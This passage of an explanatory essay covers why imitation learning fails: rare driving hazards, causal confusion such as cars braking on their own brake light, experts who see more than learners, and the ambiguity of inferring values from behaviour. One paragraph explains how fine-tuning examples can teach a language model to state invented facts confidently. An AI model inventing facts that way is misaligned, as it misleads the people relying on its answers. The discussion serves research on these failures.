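Developers can't collect near-crashes the way Physical Intelligence collected data from many kitchens. Suppose a danger occurs once in a million miles on average. A recording of 100,000 miles then has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it (e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90). For a 95% chance of at least one example, developers would need about three million miles. That example would last a few seconds among millions of ordinary ones, so it would barely affect the average penalty that behaviour cloning minimises.

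*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), an early large study of this problem from the driverless-car company Waymo, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second pieces. The researchers graded each piece's difficulty with a classifier that predicted whether Waymo's planning software would crash or nearly crash if it drove that piece in simulation. They had trained the classifier on about 86,000 pieces labelled by people. Difficult pieces are generally less common, so the grade also served as a rough measure of rarity.

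Lu and colleagues compared plain copying with a method that combines copying and reinforcement learning. The combined method maximises

expected total reward + λ × average of ln π(a | s) over the recordings

The second term is the behaviour-cloning penalty with its sign reversed, and λ sets its weight. The reward covers only safety, subtracting points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. On an ordinary street, both terms guide the policy. In a situation no driver recorded, the copying term gives no direct guidance, but the policy can still learn in simulation which actions lead to a crash.

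On the hardest scenarios, adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut failures (collisions and departures from the road) by over 38%. Imitation alone did well on easy scenarios but much worse on harder ones. Training it on only the hardest 1% of the driving data gave significantly worse results than training it on all the data, so concentrating on dangerous cases didn't make up for having few of them. Reinforcement learning alone also failed more often than the combination and produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

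All of this took place in simulation, where the other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. The improvement also came from a reward that engineers wrote by hand, like the collision penalties in ChauffeurNet. The reward helps with the dangers the engineers had in mind, but a car can do a lot of harm without coming within a metre of another vehicle or the kerb.

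### Widening the coverage in a simulator

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small project that trained a compact network to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, purely by copying demonstrations. The project widened the range of demonstrations in stages.

The first stage used about seven minutes of manual driving, after which the car could follow the road in one town. About one run in ten still ended in a collision, and failures were concentrated where there was little recorded driving. A second stage extended the recordings to hours of driving, but Kieto gives no separate driving result for it.

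For the third stage, Kieto wrote a program to make the coverage systematic. It went through every starting point on the map, worked out which turns were possible at the next junction, and let the simulator's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It kept a recording only after checking which turn the autopilot had made. The final training set contained 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours. The trained car drove for hours without a collision, including on routes it had not trained on. It also drove in an unfamiliar town with wider, more curved roads, and it sometimes steered back after leaving its lane.

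The comparison is weak evidence at best. Kieto watched these drives but did not score them. The figures for the first stage rely on Kieto's own account, because the released material includes no data or runs from that stage. The amount of data also grew along with the variety, so either could explain the improvement. Kieto proposes a controlled test, training on subsets of 7 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and 3.3 hours, but has not run it.

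The demonstrations also contained no traffic, pedestrians or bad weather, and the autopilot that made them ignored traffic lights. The car received the positions of points along its lane from the simulator's map, which may account for much of its success in the new town. Although every recording led up to a junction, 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, because a turn takes up only a few seconds of each recording. At the end of training, the error on turns was still more than twice the error on straight roads.

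### Stopping when the recordings give no guidance

If a self-driving car can't determine what to do in a blizzard, it could pull over. Goel and colleagues study learners with that option, an approach they call selective imitation. The learner needs ordinary demonstrations from the training setting, plus recordings of the same expert in the new setting that show the situations but not the actions. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows where good drivers went but not how they moved the wheel.

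In the simplest version, their method works like this:

1. Find all the candidate policies that agree with every recorded action.
2. Pick one of them to drive.
3. Use the footage from the new setting to choose a small committee from the rest. On nearly all of that footage, the committee should object no later than any other surviving policy would.
4. Drive for as long as the whole committee agrees with the chosen policy, and stop at the first disagreement.

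At the school crossing, three rules fitted the recordings: stop for pedestrians, stop when the car ahead stops, and stop where police are near. Suppose the car drives by the rule about the car ahead, and the other two form the committee. If one person is on the crossing at midnight and nobody else is about, the pedestrian rule requires braking but the chosen rule doesn't. Because the rules disagree, the car hands over control or pulls in, without needing to know which rule is right. It would also stop for a police car parked beside an empty crossing, where a good driver would carry on.

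Goel and colleagues prove that such a learner rarely stops in the setting where it trained, and that in the new setting it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. When policies always choose the same action in the same situation, the guaranteed limits on both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings of each kind, so halving them takes four times as many recordings. If policies act partly at random, the limit for the ordinary demonstrations shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many.

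The guarantee counts only what happens before the stop, so a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway still gets a perfect score. A second version counts the rest of the journey, but it assumes that an expert can take over at any time without penalty. Neither version limits how often the car stops in the new setting, and after a large change it may stop on nearly every trip. The method also needs footage of experts in the new setting, which may not exist before the car goes into use and does not exist for a danger that nobody has met.

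Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version on five simulated tasks, handing control to an expert whenever the learner stopped. They measured how much this closed the performance gap between plain copying and the expert. On a pendulum made 40% heavier, it closed 99.8% of the gap while stopping in only 2.4% of runs in the original setting. On a two-legged walker with its motors at 40% strength, it closed 51%. When the disturbance was a single shove at the start, it closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked like ordinary ones.

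The committee also has to contain policies that disagree. In one setting of the video game Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training situation. Policies trained only to match those recordings all learned that action, and the learner never stopped.

### How far more data helps

The homes experiment gives the best evidence that more data, or at least more varied data, can solve the problem. Fei and colleagues found something similar for cameras when they trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 extra recordings with varied scenes. Its success under changed viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. They had generated the recordings with the same automated system that produced the tests, so changed viewpoints were no longer new to the model. Yet success from changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

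Wilcox and colleagues ran a more controlled test in simulation. Each scene offered several possible tasks, so the robot had to use the instruction to choose between them. After training on 7,000 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 62.8% of the time on familiar tasks but only 26.4% of the time on tasks involving kinds of object missing from those demonstrations. It often failed by choosing the wrong object. When it completed a task, it was the one it had been instructed to do 87.6% of the time with familiar tasks and 44.1% of the time with new kinds of object.

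More demonstrations of each task helped almost steadily, but what the model had learned beforehand mattered more. With 10 demonstrations per task, π0.5 consistently beat the older π0 with 100. Adding demonstrations of 736 other tasks brought no consistent gain, but this evidence is weakened because Wilcox and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, so the model trained less on each example. The result still suggests that variety helps most when it is in the thing that will change.

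Wilcox and colleagues also gave control of a two-armed robot to GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model that had seen none of the demonstrations. It succeeded on 52.4% of attempts at tasks with new kinds of object, compared with 18.6% for π0.5, but on only 13.1% of attempts at operating things with moving parts. A model can evidently learn what a word refers to from sources other than demonstrations, but it may still need demonstrations or practice to learn to operate a hinge.

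More recordings therefore close a gap when engineers can foresee what will vary and afford to record it, as with kitchens, camera angles and road layouts. They help much less with events that are very rare or that good demonstrators avoid. The school crossing is an intermediate case. A recording of the midnight case would distinguish the rule about pedestrians from the rule about the car ahead. But after a thousand hours of faultless driving outside the school, the company would have little reason to think of making one.

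## Relying on cues that merely accompany the right action

A thousand more hours of driving past the school would include plenty of pedestrians, brake lights and cars ahead, but a learner could still show causal confusion by reacting to the wrong one. It can therefore act wrongly even in a scene the recordings cover thoroughly, and before any copying error has had time to grow.

### The brake light

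*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the source of the example of the car that brakes because its own brake light is on. In its thought experiment, two identical networks are trained on the same drives. One is given images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both learn to match the driver's recorded actions, but only the network trained with the dashboard covered can drive.

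In this diagram of the problem, arrows run from cause to effect:

```
scene a moment ago   ──→  scene now  ──→  braking now
        │
        ↓
braking a moment ago ──→  brake light now
```

The brake light and braking go together because both depend on the scene a moment earlier, not because the light causes the driver to brake. If someone was on the crossing then, the driver was already braking, which turned on the light. That person is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking.

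Suppose a camera takes 2,000 frames, during which the driver makes one stop lasting 100 frames, and the light comes on and goes off one frame late. The driver is braking in 99 of the 100 frames in which the light is on. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on disagrees with the driver in two frames, one at each end of the stop, so it is 99.9% accurate. But if a mechanic switched the light on at random moments, the driver would be braking in only about 5% of them, the same as at any other time. Statisticians write the 99% probability, which behaviour cloning estimates, as p(brake | light on). They write the 5% probability, which shows whether the light influences the driver, as p(brake | do(light on)), where "do" means that someone set the light from outside.

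Extra information can do harm, even though a network can learn to ignore it. A lamp that is always in the same place is much easier to detect than a pedestrian, who may be any size and half hidden by a van. Once the network can predict nearly all the braking from the lamp, hardly any penalty remains to push it towards recognising people.

To see whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues trained learners on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), hopping on one leg (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Each task had two versions, and in only one could the learner also see the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the game screen. The learners in both versions were networks with the same design, trained on the same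 demonstrations.

All the learners had almost no error on recordings held back from training. Learners without the extra cue scored closer to the demonstrator as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the learner that could see the previous action predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results by other researchers, who had trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had more collisions, though these varied a lot.

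### Finding the cause by experiment

Some statistical methods try to work out causes from records alone. They usually test whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous situation and action are known. When de Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, every input looked almost useless, including the two the demonstrator really used. The test fails in predictable environments, where robots are easiest to build, because the previous situation and action already determine the present situation, so the present inputs add no information.

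Their remedy was to experiment:

1. Train one network while hiding a random subset of its inputs in each example, so that it can later act on any chosen subset.
2. Choose a subset, let the network do the task with only those inputs, and record its total score.
3. Estimate how much each input raises or lowers the score, and choose promising inputs more often in later runs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the best subset.

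Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, so the method assumes that each input adds a separate amount to the score. On MountainCar and Hopper, it found the true causes within tens of runs. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. The method then raised the Pong and UpNDown learners to the level of learners trained without the symbol, and also improved the Enduro learner.

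In a second version, the demonstrator answers questions and nobody scores the runs. The program collects situations in which different subsets lead to very different actions, and asks the demonstrator what to do in them. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. It didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect the reason is that agreeing with an expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring well.

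The more successful version therefore needs a score for each run, which is easy to get for Pong but hard to get for good conduct. The method also works best when each input represents one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the score fell from −137 to −145 with the first version and from −140 to −165 with the second.

The learner's own actions control the brake light, so a policy that relies on it fails as soon as the learner takes over, even outside the same school and at the same time of day as in the demonstrations. A policy that relies on the car ahead can work as long as there is always a car ahead.

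### Cars that stop and never restart

A car's speed is another cue that the policy's own actions control. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a camera records ten frames a second. The driver stays put in 299 of the 300 frames and pulls away in the last. A policy that never accelerates from a standstill is right in 99.7% of these frames, but it will never leave the light.

Codevilla, López and colleagues call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They trained networks in the CARLA simulator on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving by a program with access to the exact position of everything in the scene. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stayed still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

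The share of runs that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the best driving came from training on just 10 hours. Much of each additional hour of driving repeats what the data already contains, so the data became more lopsided as it grew. The household robots improved with recordings from more homes because those added variety, while Codevilla and colleagues mostly added repetition.

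The right pressure on the brake depends on the car's speed, so covering the speedometer isn't a good solution. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image. To do this, the network has to detect visual signs that go with moving or standing still, such as a clear road or a traffic light, and it uses the same internal features to produce the driving commands. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of successful runs from 66% to 90% with no traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It made almost no difference in moderate traffic (54% to 56%), and some cars still stopped and never restarted.

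Chance also had a large influence on what the networks learned. Two networks with the same design and data differed only in the random numbers used in training. One had more collisions, often running into the vehicle in front, while the other had fewer but tended to stop when there was no danger.

### Cars that carry on as they were

A moving car can make a similar mistake, which researchers often call the copycat problem. Most drivers do much the same thing from one moment to the next, so a model can predict their next action very well by extending the car's recent motion. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the driving in nuScenes, a standard set of recordings, is so simple that models trained on it make too little use of the camera images.

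Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a test in which continuing the car's recent motion should often be wrong. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's recordings, each starting with one second of driving, and changed the destination while keeping that second the same. They searched the lanes for destinations about as far away as the original that the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes. This produced about 9,100 scenes.

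A network trained by imitation reached the original destination in 51% of scenes. With the new destinations this dropped to 21%. The network had no input for the destination and simply proposed six likely paths, so Zhou and colleagues also tried letting it follow whichever path came closest to the goal. They then added reinforcement learning, with a reward that engineers wrote for safety, smoothness and progress. The results for the new destinations, in percent, were:

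| Training | Reached the destination | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| Both | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

The combined method trained only on the original destinations, so its improvement didn't come from practising the new ones. Its main effect was that cars that would have got stuck instead reached the goal, crashed or left the road. Cars left the road in a quarter of scenes, so I wouldn't call the method a cure. The test also measures copying imperfectly. A network can fail to propose a left turn because it is extending its recent motion or because left turns were rare in the recordings, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

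### Withholding the easy cue

Many driving networks also receive a few points along the intended route, because a camera image can't show whether the passenger wants to go left or right. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) showed that networks use these points as another shortcut, heading for the nearest one when the car is in an unfamiliar position. Since the points lie in the middle of the lane, this often brings a drifting car back to safety, which partly hides the compounding errors discussed earlier.

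A route point is much less helpful when a parked vehicle stands between it and the car. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2026) gave their network three route points instead of one and fed them in earlier in the network. Its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 34 to 42 out of 100, with fewer collisions. But the car also strayed from the route about three times as often, because the points no longer pulled it back.

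KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from a research group that works on self-driving cars, tackles speed and route points together by controlling when the network gets them. Training has three stages:

1. The network learns to recognise roads, vehicles and other objects in camera images. It receives neither the speed nor the route points.
2. It learns to drive with access to the speed, but still without route points.
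3. It receives points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, each of which is missing 91% of the time.

All three points are missing in about 75% of the examples in the last stage (0.91³ ≈ 0.75), so the network still has to rely mainly on the images to drive. It also gets two images taken a second apart. With a single image, its only information about how things are moving would be the car's own speed.

In the second stage, some drivers go left at a fork and others go right, and a network trained to minimise the average distance from their paths will aim between the two. KE:SAI uses a training method that can represent both options and commit to one.

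With the same amount of computing, this order worked better than providing the route points from the start. The network trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings and roughly matched the best comparable networks on six tests. This is good evidence that the order in which a network receives its inputs affects which cues it relies on. However, the engineers had to know which two inputs the network was likely to rely on too much. They knew this from decades of work on driving, and nobody has a similar list of misleading cues for honesty.

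### The cup and the bowl

Robots that handle objects have the same problem with cues in their surroundings. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always has a bowl to its left. The robot may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl.

Suppose the bowl is always exactly 20 cm to the left of the cup. If the cup is at position c and the bowl at b, then c = b + 20 in every demonstration. These rules all fit:

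- reach for c
- reach for b + 20
- reach for the average of c and b + 20

Any other weighting also fits, so infinitely many rules are possible, and a million demonstrations with the same arrangement would not rule out any of them. If the bowl moves 30 cm and the cup stays where it is, the first rule still works, the second misses by 30 cm and the third by 15 cm. Dai and colleagues prove more generally, for linear policies, that when the inputs are perfectly correlated in training, the demonstrations determine the policy only up to a term that has no effect on the training data but starts to matter when the correlation breaks. The robot arms that closed on the air where the salad dressing usually stood probably had this kind of fault.

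In Dai and colleagues' method, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects, which takes under 15 seconds for a coffee-making task, and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it. Software blacks out everything in the image except the objects the teacher marked or mentioned, and the robot learns from what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same information from ordinary images, so the robot can work without markers or commentary.

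In one simulated test, the robot had to pick up a red block. In every demonstration, the block was on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, the CIVIL robot almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the block was on the left or right, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the other methods more than 50%.

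The comparison somewhat overstates CIVIL's advantage, because its second network also trained on images of the block in random places, labelled with the block's position. The middle of the table therefore wasn't entirely new to it. But those images included no actions, which means the robot could transfer a movement to new places once it had learned what the movement depended on.

The method depends on teachers knowing and mentioning what they respond to. If a person teaching a robot to hand out medicine reacts to a patient's frightened expression without realizing it, the software will black out the face.

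### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

Unlike in the examples so far, the true cause of the expert's action is sometimes missing from what the learner can see. The simulated experts that produce much of the training data for driving research have access to the position of every vehicle, including hidden ones. Such an expert may brake for a car behind a parked fire truck before any camera could detect the car. The learner then gets an image of a clear road with braking as the correct answer, and has to link the braking to something else in the image.

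Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the expert. They took an existing expert program and removed from its input any vehicle or pedestrian that the learner's sensors couldn't detect. Then they trained the same network on data from each version of the expert, recorded on the same routes:

| | Original expert | Expert limited to what the learner can see |
|---|---|---|
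| Expert's own driving score | 73 | 73 |
| Learner's driving score | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| Learner's collisions with vehicles, per km | 1.37 | 0.65 |
| Learner's red-light violations, per km | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The two experts drove equally well, so the improvement came from using demonstrations that could be explained from the learner's point of view. This is a large effect for data that would have looked fine to anyone watching the expert drive.

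With better sensors and a larger network as well, the learner's score rose to 62. But it scored 4 in a large town absent from its training data, on a similar scale on which the original expert scored 58.5. Matching the expert's view to the learner's clearly doesn't solve everything, and it is harder to do with human demonstrators. A programmer can delete a hidden car from a simulated expert's input, but a person who has driven past a school for ten years can't forget that children tend to run out from behind the ice-cream van.

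### Treating one's own guess as evidence

A hidden cause can lead to further errors if the learner remembers its own actions. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021), a study of models that predict sequences, describes the result as a delusion in which the model treats its own action as though a knowledgeable demonstrator had chosen it.

Suppose a hospital has a north and a south entrance, and each day only one is open, with equal probability. Ambulance drivers hear over the radio which one it is. At each of three junctions on the way, the driver takes the lane for the open entrance 90% of the time, regardless of what happened at the other junctions. Traffic sometimes blocks the lane. The recordings show which lanes the drivers took but not what they heard on the radio.

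At the first junction the learner has nothing to go on, so it picks north or south with equal probability, just as the recorded drivers did on average. Say it picks north. Among recorded drivers who took the north lane, the north entrance was open 90% of the time. A learner that has fitted the recordings perfectly will therefore continue as if there were a 90% chance that north is open. It takes the north lane at the second junction with probability

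0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Each further choice of north multiplies the odds by nine, since a driver is nine times as likely to take the north lane when north is open:

| North lanes taken so far | Chance that north is open, if a recorded driver took them | Chance that north is open, if the learner took them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 50% |

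The learner behaves as the middle column describes, but the correct behavior is in the last column. It made its first choice at random and has learned nothing about the entrances since.

Real evidence will also barely change its belief. Suppose after the third junction it passes a sign that is four times as likely to appear when the north entrance is closed. A learner that started from even odds would now put the chance that north is open at 20%. The deluded learner starts from odds of 729 to 1, and the sign reduces them to about 182 to 1, so it still puts the chance at 99.5%.

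A human driver takes the correct lane at two or more of the three junctions on about 97% of trips, while the learner does so on 50%. Yet someone who looked only at the lanes could not tell them apart, because each sequence of lanes is as common in the learner's trips as in a human driver's.

Ortega and colleagues propose treating the learner's own actions as interventions, like the mechanic switching on the brake light, so that they don't count as evidence about anything the demonstrator knew. DAgger is one way to teach this. A driver with a radio will call for the south lane just as often after the learner has gone north as after it has gone south, so the learner can learn that its own choices are not evidence of what the driver knows.

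That removes the false confidence, but the learner still doesn't know which entrance is open. A sensible person without a radio would phone the hospital. The recordings contain no phone calls because the drivers already knew which entrance was open, and demonstrations by people who know the answer don't show a learner what to do without it.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model can have the same problem. Suppose someone writing example answers looks up when a small town's bridge opened and writes "It opened in 1874". If the model learned that date in pretraining, the example teaches it to report what it has learned. If it didn't, it can't infer 1874 from the question, and the example is most likely to teach it a habit of stating exact years in answer to other questions. Once the model makes up a year, that year becomes part of the text it is continuing. In human writing, an exact year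 is a fairly good sign that the writer knew it, so the most likely continuation is just as confident.

This is a reason to expect that such examples can encourage a model to invent facts, though how much will depend on the rest of its training. It also suggests that examples of saying "I don't know" should match the gaps in the model's knowledge, which may be quite different from those of the person writing the examples.

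### Why low error can't reveal the problem

The standard check on a trained policy, measuring its error on recordings held back from training, does not reveal that the policy relies on a false cue. The same demonstrators made those recordings in the same way, so the cue still accompanies the right action. The brake light is on whenever the driver has been braking, and the bowl is beside the cup. Holding back more recordings only makes the error estimate more precise.

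The check can even rank the wrong policy higher, as it did in Pong and GTA V. A person's last action predicts their next one so well that a policy relying on it may predict recordings better than one that reacts to the road. An engineer who trains twenty networks and keeps the one with the lowest error may be selecting for causal confusion. In the ambulance example, no policy without a radio could predict the recorded lanes better than the causally confused one.

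Even the way researchers measure error can be misleading. Many driving tests have used the average distance between the planned path and the path the human took. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) points out that a car staying in its lane at a different speed can score worse than one that swerves off the road. Suppose the human drives at 15 metres per second. A car that follows the same lane at 13 metres per second falls 8 metres behind over four seconds, an average distance of 4 metres. A car that matches the human's speed but veers steadily sideways until it is 3 metres off, and perhaps on the pavement, has an average distance of only 1.5 metres.

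KE:SAI's alternative, NAVSIM, simulates the planned path for a few seconds and scores its safety, comfort and progress. A full closed-loop test goes further, and would expose the brake-light rule the first time the car met a pedestrian and the inertia problem the first time it stopped at a red light.

A closed-loop test would not necessarily expose a rule that depends on the car ahead. Outside the school at half past eight, a car with that rule could pass every morning for a year. To catch it, someone has to change the scene so that the cue and the cause no longer occur together. In a September 2026 talk included in KE:SAI's *Talks*, the computer scientist Andreas Geiger described such a test, called Fail2Drive, which puts unfamiliar objects and scenarios into simulated routes. Several leading driving models turned out to have memorised how to avoid particular obstacles, and did not respond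 to new ones.

Such a test requires someone to suspect the cue first. The company with the school recordings might think of the brake light and the car ahead, and test each. The police officer poses a different problem, because some of those drivers may really have been responding to the officer.

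## Many possible values behind the same actions

To find out whether the drivers outside the school stopped out of concern for pedestrians or fear of a fine, the company could record them when no officer is present. No amount of observed behaviour could distinguish some other pairs of motives.

The general argument from underdetermination goes like this:

1. The learner's evidence about a demonstrator's values is what the demonstrator did.
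2. What people do depends on their values and on how they choose, which includes their beliefs, their skill and their errors.
3. More than one combination of values and ways of choosing leads to exactly the same actions.
4. Some of those combinations contain values that call for very different actions in a new situation, or from a more capable agent.
5. So a learner can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still end up with the wrong values.

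The third premise is mathematical, and hardly anyone disputes it. People disagree about whether behaviour is the only evidence available, and how much has to be assumed to get round the problem.

### A reward of zero explains everything

The simplest case is in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where Ng and Russell worked out every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as

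(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward in each situation. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between situations under the demonstrator's policy and under action a. γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from each situation onwards. The condition is that taking another action once and then returning to the demonstrator's policy must never yield more expected reward than following the policy throughout.

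If R is zero everywhere, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any policy. Someone to whom nothing matters has no reason to prefer one way of driving over another, so R = 0 fits a careful driver and a drunk one equally well. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out this possibility.

Ng and Russell addressed this by picking the reward under which the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, preferring rewards that are zero in most situations. This rules out the all-zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb, because people don't necessarily care strongly about the things they do.

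### Differences that change nothing

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each one doesn't change any of the choices.

A less obvious example is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this to the reward for each move from s to the next situation s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

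Suppose the potential is minus the distance from home in kilometres, and ignore the discount. A driver then gains a point for each kilometre closer to home and loses one for each kilometre further away. Every route home from 10 km out collects 10 extra points, because a detour loses points on the way out and regains them on the way back. With a discount, the extra terms over an endless run add up to minus the potential of the starting situation, whatever the driver does. Since every plan gains the same amount, the best plan on any road network stays the best, even if a learner recovers a shaped reward instead of the original.

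### Two rewards that part on a new street

This ambiguity can be harmful at a pedestrian crossing. Suppose a driver loses 1 point for the delay of stopping under either of two rewards. The first also subtracts 1,000 points for driving at someone on the crossing, while the second subtracts them only if a police officer is present. In the recordings, an officer is always present when someone crosses, so stopping is better by 999 points under both rewards. If someone crosses at midnight with no officer present, stopping is still better by 999 points under the first reward, but driving on is better by 1 point under the second.

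Even shaping can turn harmful if the learner attaches the reward to actions. Suppose a driver approaching a person on a crossing can drive on, brake or steer onto the verge. On a dry road, braking stops the car in time. On ice, the car slides into the person if the driver brakes, but steering onto the verge still avoids them. One reward subtracts 1,000 for hitting someone. The other subtracts 1,000 for choosing to drive on, and nothing for the collision itself. Both subtract 1 for braking and 10 for using the verge.

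| | Brake | Steer onto the verge | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, penalty for hitting someone | −1 | −10 | −1,000 |
| Dry road, penalty for driving on | −1 | −10 | −1,000 |
| Ice, penalty for hitting someone | −1,001 | −10 | −1,000 |
| Ice, penalty for driving on | −1 | −10 | −1,000 |

No number of recordings from dry roads can distinguish these two rewards. On ice, a car following the second reward brakes and hits the person.

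The second reward is a shaped version of the first, with the penalty moved one step earlier, but the shift was calculated from the dry road's probabilities of where each action leads. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering economics and machine learning, distinguish this averaged form of shaping from the 1999 original, which attaches the bonus to the move that actually happens, so a skid into the person would still incur the penalty. With the averaged form, rewards that fit equally well can lead to different behaviour once the same actions have different effects.

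Rawat and Rust cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged ant learned to walk using a method whose reward absorbs the workings of the training environment. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely. A second method, which tries to separate the reward from the potential, produced a reward that let the ant learn a new way to crawl. But the guarantee for that method holds only if actions have predictable effects and the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action taken.

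### Watching the demonstrator somewhere else

Recording on icy roads as well would separate the last two rewards. More generally, observing an agent in different environments can help distinguish between its possible values. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and where two paths are equally short, it takes the one through square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y a little. In one maze with the walls rearranged, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, so y must have some value to it.

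Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a small number of them. Their procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the best situation is left. It finds the worst in the same way. For every other situation, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds to narrow down how much the situation is worth to the agent. The number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error. Valuing 1,000 situations to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about 27 experiments.

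The procedure works only if the agent always chooses optimally and the experimenter can rearrange the world at will. A driver's worst situation might be killing somebody, and nobody can offer the driver a real gamble on that.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, allow for some error. Their demonstrator is noisily rational, which means that better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen. This reveals more than perfect choice does, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. It still doesn't settle the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that every reward function of the following form fits a given policy, and that no others do:

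f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next situation)

Here λ measures how noisy the choices are, and v can be any function of the situation. With 100 situations and 3 actions, a reward function contains 300 numbers. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 200 independent numbers, leaving 100 undetermined. If v is zero, the reward for an action just measures how often the demonstrator takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it, and Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator.

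*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the ambiguity remains however rich the data from a single environment, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of situations to much more general ones. But Cao and colleagues prove that if two demonstrators share a reward function and either face sufficiently different environments or discount the future at different rates, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. "Sufficiently different" is a condition on a set of linear equations. If the environments only just meet it, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the inferred reward.

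Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each situation and infer the other rewards from it, instead of adding another environment. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, in which Lee and colleagues set the value of giving up on the story to zero. That seems reasonable for a novel. But if the fixed value is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward has a simple structure, such as being mostly zeros.

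Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward that fits the evidence, rather than looking for the one true reward, and choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. For the car at the midnight crossing, concern for people and fear of a fine are both still possible. Stopping loses at most 1 point, if the fine is what mattered, while driving on could lose 999. The car should therefore stop, even though its drivers' reason for stopping is unknown. Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest worst loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a particular use. By that measure, the school recordings are good enough for this decision, though they could be useless for another.

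This is a sensible way to handle the ambiguity, as long as the true reward is on the list. In all the results so far, the list comes from an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses.

### Planners and rewards

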